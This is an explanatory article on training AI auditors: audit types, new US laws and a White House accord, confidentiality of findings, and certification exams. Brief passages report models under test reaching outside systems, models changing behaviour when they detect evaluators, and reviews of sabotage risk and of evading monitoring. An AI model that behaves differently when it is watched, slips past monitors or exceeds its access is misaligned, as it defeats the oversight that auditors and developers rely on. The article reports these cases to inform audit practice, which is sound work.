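# How AI auditors are trained when real audit findings are confidential

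## What an AI audit is and who now needs auditors

An AI audit is an independent check of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it, against a stated requirement. The requirement may come from a law, a technical standard or a company's public promise. Auditing is one part of AI assurance, the broader work of measuring how trustworthy an AI system is and communicating the result. The field is young and most audit findings are confidential, so newcomers learn mostly from courses, templates and invented cases, and rarely from past audit files. Auditors will be needed under the AI auditing laws that several American states passed in 2026, and by the largest American AI companies, which agreed with the White House that year to hire outside auditors.

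### The parts of an audit

An audit has a criterion, evidence, a finding, a report and someone who relies on the report. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to sort X-rays by urgency, and its own rules require a named doctor to review the system's errors every month. That rule is the criterion. The auditor asks for the minutes of the last twelve reviews and receives nine. Those minutes are evidence, and so is the doctor's explanation of the gap. The finding is the auditor's recorded conclusion that the hospital did not meet its requirement in three months of the year. (When the criterion is a clause of a standard, auditors call such a finding a nonconformity.) The auditor then writes a report describing the finding, what the audit covered and what it left out. The report goes to the hospital, which is the auditee, and perhaps to an insurer or regulator who has not visited the hospital and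 must rely on the report to make a decision.

In AI work the criterion is often missing or vague. Many researchers probe a model just to see what breaks. This is useful, but it can't show that a model fails to meet a requirement if none has been set. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told the trade publication CIO Dive that safety auditing works best when there is a standard or a defined set of expectations.

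Evidence poses a different difficulty because it remains hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure, as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes. An auditor can simply check whether the minutes of a meeting exist, but a model's score on a test of, say, its willingness to deceive depends heavily on how the test was written, so the auditor has to judge how far to rely on it.

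The reader of an audit report usually knows less than the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report. Customers may take that report as an endorsement of the whole system, even if the major risks lay outside the scope.

### Three kinds of work

People who call themselves AI auditors do quite different jobs, and a person who is good at one may be useless at another.

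In a management-system audit, the auditor examines an organisation's policies, roles and procedures for AI, and may never examine a model itself. The usual criterion is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the rules, people and routines through which an organisation keeps control of its AI. The organisation must decide which of its activities the system covers, assign responsibilities, assess risks, and separately assess how its AI could affect individuals and society. It must also run internal audits and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality and incident reporting, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out. The standard sets no maximum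 error rate and no test that a model must pass. A company can therefore hold a certificate while one of its models performs badly, as long as it has a working procedure for noticing and dealing with the problem.

In a typical piece of this work, an auditor might pick five AI systems from a company's inventory, ask for the impact assessment of each, and discover that staff wrote two of them after the launch. The arithmetic is simple, but the auditor needs skill to choose the sample, interview reluctant people, and tell a procedure that staff actually follow from one written the week before.

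Certification bodies, which are firms that audit organisations against standards, issue certificates of conformity to ISO/IEC 42001. An accreditation body, usually a national one, can check that such a firm is competent and impartial. Since July 2025, there has been a dedicated standard for that check in AI, ISO/IEC 42006. ISO (2025) describes it as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, and explains that auditors need specialised knowledge to assess AI. The new standard requires certification bodies to make sure that the auditors they send are competent. Competence is therefore better regulated in management-system auditing than in the other two jobs, although this job is also the furthest from the behaviour of any actual model.

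A system audit tests one AI system for problems such as bias or error. Suppose a hiring tool screens 600 men and 400 women, and passes 180 of the men and 72 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 18%, and dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.6. A long-standing rule of thumb in American employment practice treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so an auditor using that threshold would record a finding. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, based on ratios of this kind, since 2023. The arithmetic is easy, but auditors need training to know when to distrust the numbers behind it, such as when half the applicants left the question about sex blank, when the test data don't come from the employer's real applicants, or when a ratio that looks fine for women and for older people hides a bad one for older women. An auditor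 therefore needs to know statistics, be able to handle data, and understand the law or trade in which the tool operates.

A frontier audit is an outside assessment of the safety and security of a company that builds the most capable AI models. If a developer has promised to test every new model, before release, for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the auditor would check the dated test records to confirm that the tests came before the release. The auditor would also ask whether the tests were any good, whether the testers tried hard enough to draw the ability out of the model, and whether a manager overruled a worrying result.

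A frontier auditor needs the interviewing and sampling skills of a management-system auditor as well as deep technical knowledge of the models. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance, internal controls and supporting evidence. Neither background, Desai says, automatically qualifies a person to assess everything. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, goes further. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an audit team has to mirror the development team role for role, because a role with no counterpart on the audit team escapes scrutiny. He also thinks that documents alone, even a million of them, are close to worthless, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

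A model can change its behaviour depending on who appears to be testing it, a problem that does not arise in the other two jobs as most auditors now practise them. Krywko reports an August 2026 experiment in which researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks and varied only the identity they presented. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the person appeared to work at an AI laboratory. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, so an auditor is less likely to notice the change in behaviour. Newcomers to frontier auditing enter a field whose leading practitioners disagree about basic method. Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it does not expect a test, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that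 such sampling does not let anyone anticipate new problems.

### Who now needs auditors

Until recently AI companies largely evaluated their own technology, and those that bought an outside audit mostly did so by choice. Pressure to change this grew in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models under test had reached outside systems. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams and a right to publish. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle, told Krywko that this was a recipe for "cultural capture", in which auditors who share an office with the staff come to think like them. If Edwards is right, frontier auditors must also learn how to stay independent of the companies they audit.

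#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

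- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release;
- an internal team that checks those controls and sees that the company fixes the problems it identifies;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

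The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes the terms as an invitation to the companies to police themselves.

Deadlines followed two months later. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the six signatories (with SpaceX now in place of September's xAI) agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same day, each company is to form its internal safety team and announce a timeline for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Oddly, each company is to hire its auditor a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor would presumably use, and the company will have a large role in writing those standards. The pledge is voluntary and sets no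 deadline for the auditors to finish.

The accord sets no training or qualification requirements for auditors. Desai notes that it does not define who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise through audits of very different rigour. Desai is chief executive of Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter entry rules. But Mascellino's account of the four layers supports the observation, since it includes no qualification for the external auditor beyond independence.

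#### Illinois

Illinois has gone furthest in law. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the act covers "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and retain an independent third party for a yearly audit. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explains each deviation and recommends improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A developer that skips the audit faces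 a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

The Illinois act is the only measure discussed here that requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. According to DLA Piper (2026), the act also has provisions on appropriate experience and access to all necessary materials, and the auditor must respect the developer's confidentiality requirements. It is much less clear how a person demonstrates competence. Levi and colleagues mention no examination, licence or minimum number of past audits, and the penalties they list fall on the developer.

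The act also requires audits to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. In financial auditing, "generally accepted auditing standards" refers to an established body of rules, but Krywko reports that frontier auditing has no agreed standard for what a rigorous audit involves. The first auditors under the act will therefore have to decide much of what "generally accepted" means. They may start before 2028, since Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the requirement takes effect.

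#### California and Virginia

California has begun to regulate AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that under one of them, SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups to set standards and procedures for "independent verification organisations", the firms that would check AI developers' compliance with the law. Those groups could introduce a training requirement, but the coalition, which campaigned for the bills, mentions none in its description of the act.

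The companion act, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors, which the agency must open by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct an audit that the act covers without registering. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor must pay a yearly fee, supply specified information, give the auditee a report with a signed statement that the audit followed the act, and avoid interests that would impair objectivity. An auditor may not seek or accept a job with the auditee during the audit. An earlier version would have barred such a job for a further twelve months. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry.

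That digest mentions no required course, examination or period of experience. The agency may adopt regulations and could conceivably add such a requirement, but for now the Transparency Coalition's description of the two acts as a "licensing process" is generous. A licence normally certifies that somebody has tested the holder, whereas a registry of this kind records who the auditor is and gives the state a way to punish bad conduct. Public accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the act's reporting and independence rules, and the state board that licenses them would investigate complaints. Although their licence is good evidence of training in accounts, it does not show that they can examine a machine-learning model.

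Virginia's HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the licensing of independent AI auditors and recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027 if all goes to plan. DLA Piper describes another Virginia law, SB 384, which directs officials to evaluate whether a system of verification organisations is feasible, and a draft federal bill under which the national government would license such organisations itself. None of these measures yet sets training requirements for auditors. The British government has published a plan for an AI assurance profession.

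Six of the world's most powerful technology companies are therefore due to have external auditors by the end of 2026, and Illinois will require an audit every year from 2028. Few people have worked on an audit that uncovered something seriously wrong, which would be the obvious way to gain the competence Illinois demands. Qualified frontier auditors are scarce, and those who have done such work can rarely show anyone else the file. Auditors also learn little from experience, because they often never hear about the faults they miss. A report without findings reads the same whether the system was sound or the auditor missed the problem. It is therefore an open question whether people who have rarely seen a real failure can learn to find one.

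## Why audit findings stay confidential

Contracts and professional rules keep most audit findings secret. Without the auditee's consent, the public and rival audit firms see almost nothing, but a trainee at the audit firm can see a good deal if the firm assigns them to the audit.

### The path of one finding

In the earlier example, a company's staff wrote two impact assessments after launch. Once an auditor from a certification body records this, clause 8.4 of ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers, governs who may read it. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces the clause and ISO/IEC 42006's additions for AI. The certification body must tell the client in advance what it intends to make public. Everything else is confidential unless the client publishes it.

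The whole audit team may read the note, including any trainees, because the standard lets them take part as long as a competent auditor evaluates them and takes final responsibility for their findings. The colleagues who review the report and decide whether to grant the certificate read it next, as do any who later hear an appeal. Everyone who acts for the certification body, including contractors and committee members, must keep what they learn confidential.

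The clause is vaguer about a colleague who had no part in the audit but wants to read the file. Accountants have a clearer rule. Wales (2026), in *Protecting client confidentiality*, reminds members of ICAEW, a British accountancy institute, that staff should not share client information within the firm merely because it is interesting. Only people who need a file for their role should have access to it. This rule matters for training because the findings that would teach a newcomer most are probably the interesting ones.

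The auditee receives the report and may show it to anyone, though few companies have reason to publicise a nonconformity. An assessor from the accreditation body may read the file or watch the audit to check the certification body's work. A regulator can obtain the finding if the law requires its release. In either case, the certification body must tell the auditee what it has disclosed, unless the law forbids that.

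A rival certification body normally sees the finding only if it wants to rely on the earlier certification, for example when the client has switched certifiers. It must then obtain evidence such as the old reports and the records of how the client corrected each nonconformity. The public never receives the finding but can ask whether the certificate is valid and what it covers.

### Reasons for secrecy

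Certifiers share a common standard, but the rules in a frontier audit depend on what the developer and auditor negotiate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically give outsiders non-public information under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for documenting the context of AI evaluations, warns that restrictive non-disclosure agreements might limit disclosure of critical findings. It recommends that evaluators state such contractual limits openly, which would at least alert readers that findings could be missing.

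Trade secrets are the most common reason given for confidentiality in the frontier reviews published so far. Details of how a company trains its models are valuable to its competitors, and an auditor may need those details to judge a safety claim. METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's stated purpose was to keep confidential details from helping rival developers move faster.

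A precise account of how a model evaded a company's monitoring would help the company's engineers, but it would also help an attacker. Audit findings can also include personal information. To find out why a hiring tool rejected certain applicants, an auditor may have to read their CVs, which privacy law still protects once they are in the audit file. Removing the names may not be enough if the applicant or the employer is easy to recognise from the remaining details.

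Clients can also keep confidential information from the auditors themselves. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certification body must ask the client before the audit whether any material, such as source code or raw data, is too confidential to show the audit team. The certification body then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that material. If not, the audit must wait until the client arranges access. Otherwise, the team, including any trainee, works without seeing the material.

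Fear of liability also keeps findings confidential. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) describes auditors who collect data from outside a company and work hard to protect themselves against lawsuits and retaliation. A journalist told the researchers that the legal work needed to launch even one tool was "insane", and blamed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law. Auditors hired by a company may also take on some personal risk. The audited company worries too, because a written finding shows that it knew about a fault, and anyone who later sues will want to read it.

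### The rule California dropped

California's AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, originally barred auditors from disclosing confidential information about an auditee without written authorisation, but that rule did not become law. The earlier text, which CalMatters reproduces, made exceptions for subpoenas, inquiries by regulators, lawsuits brought by the auditee, the sale of the auditor's practice and disclosures that another law specifically permitted. It also let an auditor consult another enrolled auditor about a case and share information with organisations that carry out peer review, which would have helped auditors learn, but it made no exception for teaching.

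The enacted version contains neither the ban nor the exceptions. Nor does it require anyone to publish the report that the auditee receives. Auditors are still not free to talk, since their contracts with clients continue to apply. Licensed accountants who rely on the act's exemptions must also follow their profession's code of conduct, which has its own rule on client information. The state agency in charge of the registry may add standards of professional conduct later. For now, an auditor who wants a colleague at another firm to look at a difficult case has no statewide rule to point to, and must find permission in the contract. (It is unclear whether the original exceptions would have overridden a stricter contract anyway.)

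From 2029, the act will require the registry to publish each auditor's standard operating procedure, which must name the standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or reliable. Auditors may redact trade secrets. Learners will be able to compare the methods that firms describe, but will not see the findings.

### What gets out

The certificate is the least detailed public record. A certificate of conformity to ISO/IEC 42001 lists the company, its location, the certifier, the standard, the activities covered and the dates. It also identifies the version of the company's "statement of applicability", the document that sets out which controls the company applies, and it must state that the company may not use the certificate to label products. It contains no findings, so learners cannot see from it what a nonconformity looks like. A company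 that had to correct six nonconformities can hold the same certificate as a company that had none. Learners can still practise reading the scope, which is useful because a certificate for one department's activities does not cover the rest of the company.

New York City's hiring-tool law requires employers to publish a summary of the latest bias audit. The summary gives the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rates, and the impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It also gives the number of people whose category is unknown. A learner can recompute the ratios and see how many applicants the comparison leaves out. But the summary doesn't include individual records, and it doesn't have to explain what the auditor doubted or how they resolved it.

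The European Union requires a fuller report. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year and publish the result. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) examines the act's rules on secrecy. The auditor must keep the platform's information confidential, but this duty must not hinder the audit. The platform may redact the public version of the report. The report includes the audit contract as an annex, so readers can check the auditor's terms.

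These reports set out the auditor's methods, main findings and opinion, along with recommendations when the opinion is not fully positive. Of the public documents discussed here, they come closest to a complete audit by a commercial firm. A learner can see how the auditor gets from a legal duty to a conclusion and how a professional words a failure. But the working papers and interview notes remain private, and many of the duties concern matters such as advertising or user complaints, which do not centre on an AI model.

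Reviews of frontier AI show more of the reviewer's thinking. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotage. METR rates the claims on the information provided, how good the reasoning is and how far METR agrees, and it grades each objection by severity. For example, Anthropic's main evidence that the model's autonomy was limited was a small survey of employees, and METR doubted that this would reliably catch worrying new abilities. A learner can see from this how an experienced reviewer challenges weak evidence.

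The public version of Anthropic's report had five redactions, and METR read the redacted passages. It examined what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the redactions fairly balanced Anthropic's interests against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. Anthropic attributed four redactions to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. It concluded that publishing all five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving public understanding, but that Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside.

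A learner misses more because the correspondence is private than because of the five redactions. METR notes that this correspondence resolved some of its objections. In one case, it had criticised Anthropic for not investigating why the model had become more willing to help with AI safety research, but it withdrew the objection after Anthropic shared some information about the cause. The reader learns that an expert reviewer changed position but never sees that information, which would have been the most instructive part.

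Contract terms vary widely even between the same two organisations. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic heavily redacted the assessment of research speed that METR published sixteen days later, but METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared the same day under similar terms, METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low and adds that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning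 threshold. Students can study these conclusions but cannot fully retrace reasoning that rests on redacted evidence.

Summarized or redacted public versions of audit reports will probably become the norm. Brundage and colleagues propose that boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full report, while outsiders get a summary or a redacted copy. Illinois law already provides for publishing redacted versions.

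### Whether secrecy buys candour

The usual defence of confidentiality is that auditees show more to an auditor they trust. IESBA's *Technology-related Revisions to the Code* (2023), from the board that writes the international ethics code for accountants, presents confidentiality as a public benefit because clients share information freely when they know the accountant will not pass it to a third party. The claim is plausible, though the code offers no evidence for it. A doctor who skipped three monthly reviews, for example, will probably explain the gap more frankly to an auditor than to a newspaper.

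METR's review of Claude Opus 4.6 offers a little evidence about whether developers need confidentiality to be open with auditors. During the review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and shared unflattering facts that its own report had left out. An automated scan of the model's training environments had failed on 4% of them, and an experiment on the model's ability to complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems. This private exchange improved the review, but METR published both facts, so Anthropic's openness apparently did not depend on keeping everything it said secret.

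A larger pilot supports the same conclusion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) draws on access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR had more direct access to non-public information than in earlier outside evaluations. It also had more editorial independence, because the companies had no right to approve the final report. This suggests that companies don't grant access only in exchange for control over publication. They could still redact or anonymise their own information, however, and until they had approved its use, they could leave the pilot without anyone announcing it.

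METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected the design of the pilot and some of its judgement calls. It challenged relatively few redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and these choices may all have been reasonable. But because of them, a learner who reads the report sees fewer of the awkward details than the reviewers did.

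Auditors can also get access without being trusted. The Digital Services Act legally requires platforms to cooperate, and a certification body can refuse to start an audit until it sees what it needs. But while an auditor can use these powers to demand a log file, they can't easily force an engineer to mention a concern. If Chiodo is right that auditors mainly need access to people, employees' candour is worth protecting.

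Fear of leaks by auditors may be exaggerated. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) points out that developers regularly try to recruit researchers from their competitors, so employees may be more likely than auditors to carry know-how to a rival. Auditors can also receive formal training in handling sensitive information and sign contracts that hold them accountable. These are good reasons to show auditors more information, but they do little to justify publishing audit findings.

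On balance, the candour argument is a fair reason to keep identifiable findings from the public and competitors, although the evidence is thin and nobody knows what Anthropic would have told a reviewer who was free to publish everything. It is a much weaker reason to keep findings from trainees at the audit firm, who have the same duty of confidentiality to the client as their colleagues.

### What a trainee may see

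Professional rules are generally written on the assumption that trainees will see confidential material. SAICA's *Code of Professional Conduct* (2024), which applies to South African chartered accountants, cites training regulations that require trainees to keep the affairs of their training office and its clients confidential. Trainees would not need this duty if they never saw those affairs. Certification bodies must also require clients to accommodate, where applicable, observers such as trainee auditors. The client keeps some control because it and the certification body must agree on the presence of observers before the audit.

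IESBA's code also allows a firm to use its files to teach staff who were not on the audit team, if the client authorises it. A client can give general permission for internal training, so an audit firm could ask for that in its standard contract. The code suggests telling the client what the firm will use, for what purpose, and whether anyone could identify the client from the result.

An accountant who moves to another firm may use prior experience there but not confidential information. Similarly, an AI auditor who has learned to compare the date of every impact assessment with the launch date can keep doing so at any firm, but can't tell new colleagues which company failed that check. The auditor may have to leave out so much detail that those colleagues learn little from the case.

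Access to information is narrower in frontier audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies share certain information with only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. The most junior member is presumably the easiest to exclude.

Students who don't work for an audit firm have the least access to real findings, even when their teacher works for one. ISO/IEC 42006 lets certification bodies lecture on public courses about AI management systems without a conflict of interest, provided that they give only generic and publicly available information. The rule is meant to stop certifiers from advising companies they may later audit, but it also means that lecturers must leave out the real nonconformities they have seen.

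## Courses, exams and certificates for AI auditors

People who want to audit AI but don't work for an audit firm can take a course that ends in an exam and a personal certificate. "ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor", for example, is a title that a training organisation awards to a person, and is separate from the certificate a company receives for its management system. Because past audit findings are confidential, a personal certificate may be most of the evidence clients have when judging an auditor.

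### From enrolment to lead auditor

PECB, which trains and certifies professionals, offers a typical route. Its *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor* describes a five-day course that requires only a basic understanding of the standard and of AI. The first day introduces AI management systems, the second covers audit principles and preparation, the third on-site work, and the fourth closing the audit. Participants take the exam on the fifth day. They receive more than 450 pages of material, practise on quizzes and essay-type exercises, and can retake a failed exam free of charge within a year.

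The exam has 80 multiple-choice questions and lasts three hours. The pass mark is 70%, or 56 correct answers. PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme*, last revised in July 2026, allots 12 questions to the principles of AI and AI management, and eight to the requirements of the standard. The other 60 are about auditing:

- 19 on conducting an audit;
- 16 on audit concepts, such as what counts as evidence;
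- nine on preparing an audit;
- nine on managing a programme of audits;
- seven on closing an audit.

PECB states no separate minimum for any subject, so a candidate could get all 12 questions on AI principles wrong and still pass by answering 56 of the other 68 correctly. This matters less in a management-system audit than it would in other AI audits, but a client shouldn't assume that a certified lead auditor understands how a model works.

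Candidates who pass do not automatically become lead auditors. PECB uses the same exam for four grades and separates them by experience:

| Grade | Years of work | Years of that in AI | Hours of audit work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional Auditor | None | None | None |
| Auditor | 2 | 1 | 200 |
| Lead Auditor | 5 | 2 | 300 |
| Senior Lead Auditor | 10 | 7 | 1,000 |

Someone who has passed the lead auditor exam may be a Provisional Auditor who has never taken part in an audit. The 300 hours required of a Lead Auditor come to about 38 eight-hour working days. The highest grade requires seven years of experience in AI, which can't all be with ISO/IEC 42001 because the standard is only three years old.

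PECB says the hours should include nine activities: planning an audit, managing an audit programme, drafting audit reports, drafting nonconformity reports, drafting working documents, reviewing documents, auditing on site, following up nonconformities and leading a team. It sets no minimum for any of them, so an applicant could have done most of the hours at a desk.

The 300 hours of audit experience that PECB requires apparently don't have to involve AI. PECB labels them "MS [management system] audit/assessment experience", and neither the course page nor the scheme requires the management system to be one for AI. As the rules are written, a person could spend all 300 hours auditing factories' quality procedures, meet the AI requirement through two years of other work, and become a certified AI lead auditor without having audited an AI management system. PECB may be stricter when it reviews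 applications. There is a practical case for a loose rule, because the standard is so new that few people could have logged 300 hours on it in the scheme's first years.

To prove their experience, applicants send PECB a CV and two references, and list for each employer the dates, the project, the hours and a person who can confirm them. PECB then checks the application and CV for the required number of hours. It does not ask for a past audit report, which most applicants would have no right to share. Auditors can disclose their hours without breaking a client's confidence, but an hour count measures only time spent, so an auditor who overlooked serious failures can submit the same log as one who found them.

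The certificate is valid for three years. To renew it, a Lead Auditor pays a maintenance fee and reports 90 hours of professional development. Private study and conferences count alongside audit work, so it seems possible to renew without doing another audit.

### Five other programmes

The British Standards Institution (BSI) offers the *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Lead Auditor Practitioner Qualification*, which takes seven days in a classroom and prepares people to lead audits of suppliers or audits for certification. BSI also recommends it to consultants and to security and quality professionals. Participants receive a certificate for each course and exam they complete. In its description, BSI doesn't list any prerequisites or say what form the exams take or whether the qualification expires.

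ISACA, an international association with many IT auditors among its members, designed its Advanced in AI Audit certificate for people who already have an audit credential. According to ISACA's *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one*, anyone with the association's CISA certificate for information-systems auditors qualifies, as do internal auditors and accountants who have certain other titles and work in IT audit or advice. The exam has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts 150 minutes. AI operations make up 46% of it, governance and risk 33%, and auditing tools and techniques 21%. On PECB's exam, by contrast, three-quarters of the questions are about auditing. The difference makes sense because ISACA's candidates have already shown that they can audit, while PECB's may be new to it.

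BABL AI, a firm that audits algorithms, uses its certificate programme partly to train its own staff. Its *AI & Algorithm Auditor Certificate Program Handbook* (2024) describes five courses, on machine learning, risk assessment, governance, the statistics of testing, and auditing itself. Anyone can enrol and earn a certificate for each course by watching the lectures and scoring at least 70% on the quizzes. Full certification also requires a project, a final exam and a signed code of ethics. The firm's current course page, *AI and Algorithm Certificate Program*, recommends knowing algebra, basic calculus and introductory statistics.

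ForHumanity, a nonprofit, writes its own audit criteria for laws such as the EU's AI Act and New York City's rules on hiring tools, and certifies people who have learned them. Most of its courses are recorded lectures. Learners begin with a foundations course and then choose a law or subject. The training is free, according to ForHumanity's announcement of its Canadian division, and anyone can use it to enter the field. A graduate should know one set of criteria in great detail, which helps if clients or regulators accept those criteria.

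IEEE, a professional organisation for engineers, certifies people to apply its AI ethics framework, which covers accountability, transparency, privacy and algorithmic bias. It asks for a year of work experience with AI, although elsewhere it accepts a year of project management instead. Candidates take a course of three and a half days or study on their own, then sit an exam. A further class leads to the title of Lead Assessor.

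The table compares the six programmes. "Not stated" means that the issuer's description of the programme does not mention the point.

| Programme | Prerequisites | Length | Assessment | Practical work | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PECB Lead Auditor | Basic knowledge for the course; five years of work and 300 audit hours for the title | Four days of teaching and an exam day | 80 multiple-choice questions; 70% to pass | Class exercises; audit hours logged at work | Every three years, with 90 hours of professional development |
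| BSI Lead Auditor Practitioner | Not stated | Seven days | Exams; form not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| ISACA Advanced in AI Audit | An approved audit or accountancy credential | No compulsory course | 90 multiple-choice questions; 450 to pass on a scale from 200 to 800 | None beyond the earlier credential | Every three years, through continuing education |
| BABL AI auditor certification | None to enrol | Five courses of one to two weeks each, plus a project | Quizzes, a marked project, and an exam of about 40 multiple-choice and short-answer questions | The project | Every year, through a short exam, continuing education or both |
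| ForHumanity Certified Auditor | Foundations course | Varies; the hiring-tools course takes five weeks | A series of exams | Not stated | Continuing education; interval not stated |
| IEEE CertifAIEd Professional | One year of relevant work | Three and a half days, or self-study | Exam; form not stated | Workshops in some courses; a separate class for Lead Assessors | Every three years |

O*NET OnLine's *Certification*, an entry in an American database of occupations, gives the renewal terms for ISACA's certificate and states that holders don't have to retake the exam.

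All six programmes focus on management systems, legal compliance or single AI systems. None offers a qualification in frontier auditing, so a certificate from any of them would do little to show that an auditor has the expertise in frontier-model safety that Illinois will require.

### What the exams can show

Suppose an examiner wants to know whether a candidate would notice, without a hint, that a company wrote two of its impact assessments after launch. A live task can test this, but a recall question or a written scenario can't. A recall question, the easiest approach, might ask whether ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment, and a correct answer would show only that the candidate knows the rule. In a written scenario, the examiner would describe the company in a paragraph, give the dates and ask what the auditor should do next. The candidate would have to apply the rule and use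 some judgement, but by giving the dates the examiner has already hinted that they matter. In a live task, the candidate would receive a folder of documents and an hour with a busy manager, and would have to think of comparing the dates.

Multiple-choice exams can test recall and, with well-written scenarios, some judgement. PECB classifies 44 of its exam's 80 questions as measuring "evaluation", the highest level of understanding it uses, and the other 36 as measuring comprehension, application and analysis. Its practice quizzes include scenarios, so the exam probably tests more than memory. But because the answers are listed, candidates never have to form a judgement unaided.

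Guessing also makes the pass mark of 56 less demanding than it looks. If each question has four options, a candidate who knows the answers to 48 questions (60%) and guesses the other 32 will on average guess eight correctly, for a total of 56. That candidate therefore has roughly an even chance of passing, and a better one if they can rule out some of the wrong options.

Candidates for ISACA's exam choose the best of four answers to each question and lose no marks for wrong ones. ISACA bans paper and calculators, so it can hardly ask candidates to work through a set of test results. It converts the number of correct answers to a common scale, on which the pass mark is 450, so that results from different versions of the exam are comparable. Candidates learn how they did in each subject but not which questions they got wrong, so those who fail can't use the exam to find a specific misunderstanding.

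BABL AI's exam is more demanding. Candidates read case studies, such as one about software that ranks job applicants, and answer some of the questions in their own words. These answers show whether a candidate can explain a problem, and they can't be guessed from a list. But the case writer has again decided which facts to include. The handbook also describes much of what students should learn with verbs like "recognize", "list" and "know". In the auditing course, for instance, students learn to list the types of audit evidence and to recognize the difference between two levels of assurance, both of which they could master without having collected any evidence.

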